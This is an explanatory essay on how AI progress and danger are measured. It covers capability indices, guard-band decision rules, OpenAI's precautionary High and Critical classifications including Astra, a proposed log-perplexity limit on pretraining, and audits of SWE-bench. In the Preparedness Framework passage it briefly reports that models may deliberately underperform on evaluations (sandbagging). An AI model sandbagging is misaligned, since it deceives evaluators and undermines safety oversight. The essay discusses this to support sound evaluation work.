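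The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference C_m − D_b the same, so the predicted scores don't change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Epoch therefore has to fix two points by convention. Ho and colleagues tied the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

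These are the constants a and k from the monitor example in another form. The value 150 means nothing by itself, but the ratio of the gap between two models to the gap between two others is the same under any convention. Epoch AI makes the same point about trends: the size of a slope is meaningless by itself, but a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Past scores can shift slightly between editions because Epoch fits all the data jointly. When a new model takes an old benchmark, its result changes the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capability of every model that took it earlier. Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, since few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

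In June 2026, ProPakistani reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Both had risen by more than a point, but the gap between them was still about one point. Anyone following the trend should therefore take all the scores from one edition. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 161.1 in the September data, which is about level with Fable 5's June score but 1.4 points below its September score.

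Even within one edition, gaps this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. The 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5's reported lead is about an eighth as wide as either interval. The intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in this comparison, because each describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models, and errors in the estimated difficulty of shared benchmarks move Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro together.

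The slope over two years is much clearer. Epoch fitted a straight line through the reasoning models that had the highest score when they came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Their line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Progress has therefore been more than twice as fast among reasoning models, and this ratio is the meaningful result because it would be the same in any units.

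Several other checks support a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four metrics, including the index. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, which Epoch built from WeirdML results, showed none, possibly because recent training hasn't focused on that kind of task or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch also checked whether more frequent releases could make progress look faster, and its main conclusions held. But several curves fitted each metric well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate.

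Changes in slope are also harder to detect than slopes. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. The metrics that show acceleration mainly measure programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Biases can also differ between groups of models. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far those models lag.

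The equal spacing of the scale is also partly an assumption. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But how much capability each gain in score represents depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. A different curve, applied to the same scores, would usually leave the models in much the same order but change the distances between them. A claim that one model is better than another is therefore safer than a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

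### From a trend line to a date

Critics worry that people will extend a trend line to some important level and read off the date. This is a claim about a threshold, though it looks like one about a trend, so the constant bias no longer cancels.

Suppose the true value is now T₀ and rises by k points a year, and the level that matters is L. The true value will reach L in (L − T₀)/k years. Someone who estimates the date from a metric with a constant bias B will get (L − T₀ − B)/k, which is wrong by B/k years. A bias of 7 points moves the estimate by six months if the true value rises 14 points a year, and by 14 months if it rises 6 points a year. On an index with an arbitrary level, the bias is a mistake about where L lies, and there may be no good way to locate L.

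Ho and colleagues made a forecast of this kind, which they call naive. They extended their original scale's slope of 0.55 units a year for three years, which gave a capability of around 4.4 units in October 2028. Nobody knows what a model with 4.4 units can do, so they converted the figure into METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. The result was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential. The slope could plausibly be from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, a difference of only 0.66 units after three years, but the conversion turns this into an elevenfold difference in task length.

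Such an interval also assumes that the trend continues. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They chose that date as the worst case for their method. They note that slower growth in computing power could reduce the slope, while AI systems that help with AI research could increase it.

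A precise forecast of a metric may not predict the event people care about. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that many readers took METR's trend as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. METR's tasks were technical and had clear success criteria. On METR's own 16-point scale of messiness, the tasks from its two harder sets averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models could complete month-long tasks like these and still fail at much of what people do in their jobs, so the trend doesn't show when AI could replace most workers, even if it continues unchanged.

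People who use trends carefully can accept all this and still make short-term forecasts of the metric itself. Epoch compares its curves mainly by how well they predict scores in the six months after the data they were fitted to. With its September 2026 data, it extends the trend for reasoning models only to the start of 2027, when the line reaches 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. New models will soon show whether that forecast was right, but not the index score at which an AI system can replace most workers, because no system has yet done so.

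## The view that a flawed metric can set off a decision if the threshold allows for error

Developers often have to make decisions about a model before they can measure it well. OpenAI was in this position in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for users. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible," according to Fortune (2025).

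On this view, waiting for a better measure is itself a decision. While a developer waits, it either leaves a model in use without extra safeguards, which may cause harm, or withholds it from people who would benefit. The developer therefore needs a rule for how much evidence is enough, and the rule should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the true value is past the line that matters. If the developer acts and the value is not past the line, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it doesn't act and the value is past the line, the cost is that of a miss, M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of not acting is pM, so acting is better when:

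pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when p exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If it acted 20 times with p at exactly 5%, it would expect 19 false alarms and one prevented miss, and the harm from the false alarms would equal the harm prevented.

Under this rule, the threshold depends on the action. Suppose that a miss causes a loss of 190 units and that any of three precautions would prevent it. The loss from an unnecessary precaution is 1 unit for isolating the test servers, 10 for delaying the release and 100 for cancelling the product. The developer should isolate the servers when the probability of harm reaches about 0.5%, delay at 5% and cancel only at 34%. A developer can therefore have enough evidence to delay a release but not to cancel the product.

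### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for setting a safety margin, called a guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to checking whether products meet their specifications, describes it.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true value on some scale is above 50, and a test of it has a standard error of 4. If the reading is r, the probability that the true value is above 50 is:

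p = Φ((r − 50)/4)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. It equals 5% at z = −1.64. A developer that wants to act at a 5% probability should therefore act once the reading reaches 50 − 1.64 × 4 = 43.4. The guard band runs from 43.4 to 50.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability at which to act | Reading at which to act |
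|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 46.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 44.9 |
| 19 | 5% | 43.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 40.7 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 37.6 |

The developer doesn't need to know exactly how bad a miss would be. Two people who disagree about this by a factor of five, one saying 19 and the other 99, would set their thresholds for acting less than 3 points apart.

The margin produces false alarms. A model whose true value is 40 would give a reading above 43.4 about one time in five. A more precise test would produce fewer false alarms. With a standard error of 2, the developer could wait for a reading of 46.7, which a model at 40 would almost never reach.

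A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of police who measure drivers' speed with a radar that has a standard error of 2%. If they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should ticket only drivers whose reading is at least 107 km/h. Requiring that much certainty amounts to treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

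The guide calls the two mistakes consumer's risk and producer's risk, because a consumer often pays for a faulty product that passed inspection, while the producer pays for a good one that failed. Similarly, an AI company bears most of the loss from holding back a harmless model, but much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will make its guard band too narrow. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that measurement alone can't settle.

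### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 43.4 depends on three assumptions: the errors are normally distributed, the developer has little other information about the true value, and the test has no unknown bias.

The normal curve is usually a reasonable approximation for an average over many tasks, but a developer may have to estimate the standard error from a few runs. With ten runs, the multiplier for 5% rises from 1.64 to 1.83, so the developer should act once the score reaches 42.7. The approximation matters more at very low probabilities, which depend on the far tail of the curve, where evaluators have little data.

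Other information about the model can matter much more. Suppose that earlier evidence puts its true value at about 40, with a standard error of 4. The best estimate is the average of 40 and the reading, with a standard error of 2.8. The chance that the true value is above 50 reaches 5% only when the reading is 50.7, so the guard band disappears. If the earlier evidence had put the true value at 50, for example because the last few models had improved quickly, the developer should act on any reading of 40.7 or higher. For the same reason, the calculation should include how common the danger is among similar models.

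An unknown bias is the most serious problem. OIML assumes that the evaluator has already corrected for every important bias they know of. If the test understates the true value by 5 points and nobody knows it, a model that scores just under 43.4 has a 35% chance of being past the line, not 5%. A developer that suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction can widen the guard band. If the bias could plausibly be about 5 points either way, the combined standard error is √(4² + 5²) = 6.4, and the developer should act on scores of 39.5 or higher. Repeating the test until its random error is 1 point would raise that cutoff only to 41.6, because the possible bias remains.

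The guide also treats the limit as a fixed number. That works for the mercury in waste water, where a regulation sets the limit, but often not for AI, where nobody knows exactly at which score a model becomes dangerous. An uncertainty of 3 points about the limit has the same effect as an error in the test. Combined with the test's standard error of 4, it gives a total standard error of 5, so the developer should act once the score reaches 41.8. The limit may apply to a rate of change, as in Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, in which case the developer has to estimate growth, and that estimate has its own error.

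### Ruling a danger out or in

Many tests are informative in only one direction. For example, a test might check whether a model knows the basic biology needed to make a weapon. A model that fails probably can't help much with the harder steps, but one that passes may still be harmless, because making a weapon also takes practical skill.

Suppose other evidence gives a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass the test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.5%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 33%. A developer that acts when the chance of danger reaches 5% should add safeguards after a pass, even though the model is probably harmless.

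A successful demonstration is stronger evidence than a failed one. If experts get a model to break into a well-protected computer, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, someone with better tools or more patience might still succeed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones would succeed at such a test. A success raises the chance of danger to 93%, but a failure lowers it only to 11%. A developer that acts when the chance reaches 5% couldn't clear the model with this test alone.

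OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". To get closer to the ceiling, OpenAI tests versions of the model that rarely refuse and gives them the best supporting software available. A model could also underperform deliberately, which the framework calls sandbagging. One listed response is to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score if it tried.

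A high score doesn't always prove that a model has an ability, since the model may have seen the answers in training. An evaluator therefore has to know which way a test can err before using it to rule an ability in or out.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work. OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to reach a level, even without a formal decision.

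OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the ChatGPT agent decision in its *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

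OpenAI took longer to reach this point in cybersecurity. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be very capable but still below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The company again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but said it "cannot rule out the possibility".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI used similar words about the next level, Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, did well enough in preliminary tests that the company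 could not rule out that it had reached this level.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go more slowly until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

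OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

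The evidence in August was enough to justify precautions, and the expert tests in September were strong enough to confirm the capability. The cost rule supports taking precautions before the capability is confirmed. Three and a half weeks of delay and tighter security do far less harm than a major cyberattack, so OpenAI could reasonably act on a modest probability while it collected better evidence. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) again described the model as Critical. The precautions also have drawbacks for users, since OpenAI expects its safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

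But "cannot rule out" is a vague standard. Nobody can rule out a capability with certainty, so the phrase must stand for some probability, which could be 2% or 40%. The OpenAI framework bases the decision on a holistic judgement of the evidence, which lets the company take account of a test's weaknesses but makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. If the company published its limit, standard error and cost ratio, anyone could work out whether a reading should have triggered action.

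It is also hard to learn from these decisions how often such alarms are false. OpenAI says its suspicion about Astra was correct. But if nobody uses ChatGPT agent to make a weapon, that won't show whether the safeguards prevented it or the model was never capable of helping.

### A shared limit based on log-perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to development, based partly on how well their models predict text. OpenAI published his post along with figures for its own models.

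A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators test it on held-out text, which means text that was not in its training data. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Log-perplexity is also known as the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. For example, if a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5. It predicts about as well as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens each time.

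Pachocki's figures come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason step by step. OpenAI's main test data here is its own internal code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
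| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

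Pachocki argues that this metric will remain informative while benchmarks go out of date. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research that improves it. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics.

He proposes that companies agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define that condition as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window and test the safety arguments for them before anyone first uses them.

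OpenAI published the proposal with four weaknesses that Pachocki identified himself:

- Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Its value lies in the new abilities that tend to appear as it falls.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering it.
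- It can't fall to zero, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is.

The size of an improvement is hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to produce larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor.

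### What the critics add

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the metric but reports several doubts about it. One is that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

Differences between tokenizers could matter a lot, because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the model has a log-perplexity of 0.90, for a total of 900. If another model's tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and that model predicts the whole file equally well, its log-perplexity is 1.00. The first model then looks about level with GPT-4, and the second looks worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total by the file's length in bytes would remove this difference. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests such a measure, bits per byte, for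 comparing companies.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Code is also a narrow test of general ability. Pachocki considers it a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, but he chose it because OpenAI relies on the code figures most today.

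The gains from reasoning training are the clearest problem. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. He also questions how much of the recent leap in mathematics Pachocki can attribute to better prediction, since many other things improved at the same time.

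Others consider the metric useful despite these faults. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because developers have learned to train better models with the same amount of computing power.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the data a special case, so a wider agreement would need test data that every company could use.

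### A trend, a limit or both?

Log-perplexity works well for tracking one company's progress in pretraining, as long as the test data and tokenizer stay the same. Mowshowitz similarly says that comparisons within a family of models matter most at first. But log-perplexity is a poor measure of progress in general. Someone who followed only this number from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have concluded that very little had changed.

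A very low value of the metric is a good reason for caution, because it indicates a stronger base model than any that developers have studied. But a higher value doesn't show that a model is safe, since further training can add dangerous abilities without changing the metric. Companies would therefore need to combine a limit on the metric with direct tests of what their models can do. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include such tests.

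They would also need a guard band above the limit, because lower values are the worrying ones. If the limit is 0.70, the standard error is 0.01 and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should stop when the metric falls to about 0.716. The tokenizer in the earlier example changed the result by 0.10, about six times the width of that guard band. A common limit therefore makes little sense until companies agree on the test data and the unit.

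Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a weaker objection. A speed limit of 100 km/h is useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that speed, because drivers know the limit and police can check whether they obey it. Log-perplexity has a similar advantage, since a developer can measure it during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. Deciding when to lift the limit may be harder. If it is to be lifted once there is a better way to monitor models, companies will have to agree on how to measure whether the new monitors work.

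## The view that an unvalidated score should not decide anything important

A guard band works only if the developer knows roughly how large the error is. In August 2026, Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, argued that nobody has this information for most tests of AI agents. Companies still use the scores to justify releasing agents, certifying them as safe and telling regulators that they comply with the law. Caban thinks companies shouldn't use a score for these purposes until someone has checked what it measures.

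### Three layers of error

Caban divides an agent evaluation into three layers and gives each one a validity between 0 and 1.

- Task generation (V₁) is how closely the tasks in the test match the mix of tasks that would represent the construct. A practical estimate is the share of 100 sample tasks that experts consider faithful to it.
- Simulated users (V₂) is how closely an agent's results with simulated users match its results with real people on the same tasks. A test without simulated users gets a 1.
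- Judgment (V₃) is how well the grader agrees with independent human judgements.

The validity of the whole test is then at most the product of the three:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Suppose a test loses 30% of the valid signal in the first layer, 20% in the second and 25% in the third. It retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of that signal, even though each loss looks tolerable by itself. Caban recommends independent validation before anyone bases a consequential decision on a test with an upper bound of 0.50 or less. He thinks the developer should redesign the test if the bound is 0.30 or less.

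The second layer can also differ between groups of users. In a study that Caban cites, the mismatch between simulated and real users was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test that predicts an agent's success fairly well for one group may therefore mislead a developer about another.

### Agreement between graders

Caban measures the third layer with an agreement coefficient. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases on which two graders agree, can mislead when nearly all cases have the same label, because the graders would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

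α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is how often the graders disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree if someone paired the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

For example, two graders label 100 transcripts as bad or harmless. They agree that 94 are harmless and one is bad, and disagree on the other five, so 7 of their 200 labels are "bad". Random pairs of these labels would disagree 6.8% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.05/0.068, or about 0.26. If half of the labels were "bad", random pairs would disagree about 50% of the time, and the same 95% agreement would give an alpha of 0.90. Alpha also works with more than two graders, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a 1 and a 5 are further apart than a 4 and a 5.

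Caban proposes a minimum alpha for each kind of use:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on a release or supporting a legal or regulatory claim | 0.80 |

The lowest figure comes from Krippendorff, who considers 0.667 enough for tentative conclusions and 0.800 for reliable ones. The 0.70 is Caban's own proposal. He warns that companies could treat meeting these minimums as a formality, even though graders who meet them may still be measuring the wrong thing.

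Many automated graders would fall short. Caban cites a study that measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient for two graders. A program that searched for an expected piece of text agreed with human graders barely better than chance, at 0.049. A single language model's agreement with human graders was 0.567, and a panel of three models reached 0.432. Two people agreed with each other at 0.835.

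Human raters don't always agree either. When three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, their alpha was −0.20, worse than chance. Caban would define more precisely what counts as a safe response rather than lower the minimum. Under his rule, no such score could decide a release until someone had done that.

### The survey of 55 papers

Caban surveyed 55 agent evaluation papers from 2022 to 2026 to find out how often researchers check their graders. He divided the subject into nine categories, such as major benchmarks and safety annotation, and picked papers for their prominence, venue and relevance. He defined some categories by the fault he expected to find there, so the results don't show how common these faults are across the field.

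Caban reports that 26 of the 55 papers gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. His table suggests the number should be 31, because another five gave only raw percentages. But five of the 55 rated nothing themselves, so they had no agreement to report. Caban also judged that the statistic was missing, unsuitable or incomplete in 44 papers, or 80%.

Caban did the original coding alone, then had three language models from different companies code the full text of every paper five times. The four coders agreed well on which statistic each paper used (alpha 0.834), but much less on whether it suited the paper's design (alpha 0.536, below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work). Their estimates of the share of papers with a fault ranged from 61% to 84%, and 8 to 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence didn't appear in the papers. The count of missing statistics is therefore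 much better supported than the 80% figure, and Caban says his argument needs only the count.

### Does the bound hold?

Caban calls his bound a heuristic, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the three numbers are the shares of test cases that each layer handles properly. If the layers fail independently, all three handle 42% of cases properly. If they tend to fail on the same cases, that share could be as high as 70%, and if they fail on different cases, it could be as low as 25%. So 0.42 is an upper limit only if the layers fail independently. Caban discusses only dependence that makes a test worse than the bound suggests, which he expects when one company's models write the tasks, simulate the users and grade the results.

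Agreement coefficients also aren't shares of validity, so an alpha of 0.75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the validity is gone. With that alpha, a large enough test will still rank two models correctly if the grader makes random mistakes at the same rate on both, but it could rank them wrongly if the mistakes favour one model's style. Multiplying alpha by a measure of how representative the tasks are gives a number that is hard to interpret.

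The model is also difficult to apply. Caban tried it on four well-known agent benchmarks and couldn't estimate the third layer for any of them. Three of the benchmarks score answers with a fixed rule, such as running a set of software tests. A fixed rule always gives the same answer the same score, so there is no disagreement between graders to measure, but the scores can still be consistently wrong. Caban's example is a rule that checks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France, and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The fourth benchmark uses a language model to grade some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of its grades with human ones.

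Some of the estimates for the first layer are loose too. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, gets 0.59 because adding more test cases changed 41% of its leaderboard, but that percentage isn't the share of its tasks that are faulty.

Caban's formula therefore can't show how valid a particular benchmark is, but his case against relying on unvalidated scores doesn't depend on the formula. If nobody has checked whether a grader accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work, a developer has no basis for assuming that its errors are small. In Kane's terms, the inference from performance to score has no support. OpenAI ran this check on two versions of SWE-bench in 2026 and abandoned both.

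### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, which the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 tasks selected to exclude faulty ones. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks, three developers per task, and discarded any task in which even one of them found a serious fault, which removed 68% of the tasks.

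Many faults survived even this screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.
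- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single problem, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. Models often failed those tasks, so they were the most likely to have faults of this kind. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%, and Epoch now labels the benchmark flawed.

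OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting whose name GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Narrow tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a given score could be too high or too low overall.

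A test can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR scaled the agents' results to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the agents' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, but others broke different code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work.

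These findings undermine earlier uses of the score, which was never a good estimate of the share of real problems an agent could fix to a maintainer's satisfaction. It also became a poor measure of progress among the best models, whose scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

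Forecasts based on the score are even less reliable. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, converted scores into time horizons, METR's measure of task length. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% converted to 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% to 34 hours. The commenter warned that such figures "could really be anything" unless one knows the highest score the benchmark allows.

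In 2024, OpenAI also used the score in safety decisions, as one of several evaluations for tracking whether its models had reached the Medium level of risk from autonomous action. The audit means that a score just below a fixed threshold would have been a weak reason to consider a model safe. It doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged any model, because the company had other evidence.

### SWE-bench Pro

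In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

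The reviewers found that some tests were too strict or checked too little, and that some descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI had an interest in the audit's result. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out as the company released GPT-5.6 Sol. Its previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to R&D World (2026). But Artificial Analysis also doubted the benchmark and had already removed it from its index of coding agents in June, because some models copied the solution from the project's history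 of changes.

The choice of coding test changed which agent ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's index. When the company replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

The trend is more reliable. Researchers had used the benchmark to track progress over time, as in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. Going from failing every broken task to passing every one would account for at most 34 of those points. At least 23 points came from tasks that the engineers didn't judge broken, although copied solutions could explain some of that gain.

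### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% means that Mythos 5 passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56.

This is possible because a model can still pass some broken tasks. If the tests check too little, an incomplete fix will pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. A model can also guess a missing requirement from the surrounding code, remember the original solution from training, or find it in the project's history. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks.

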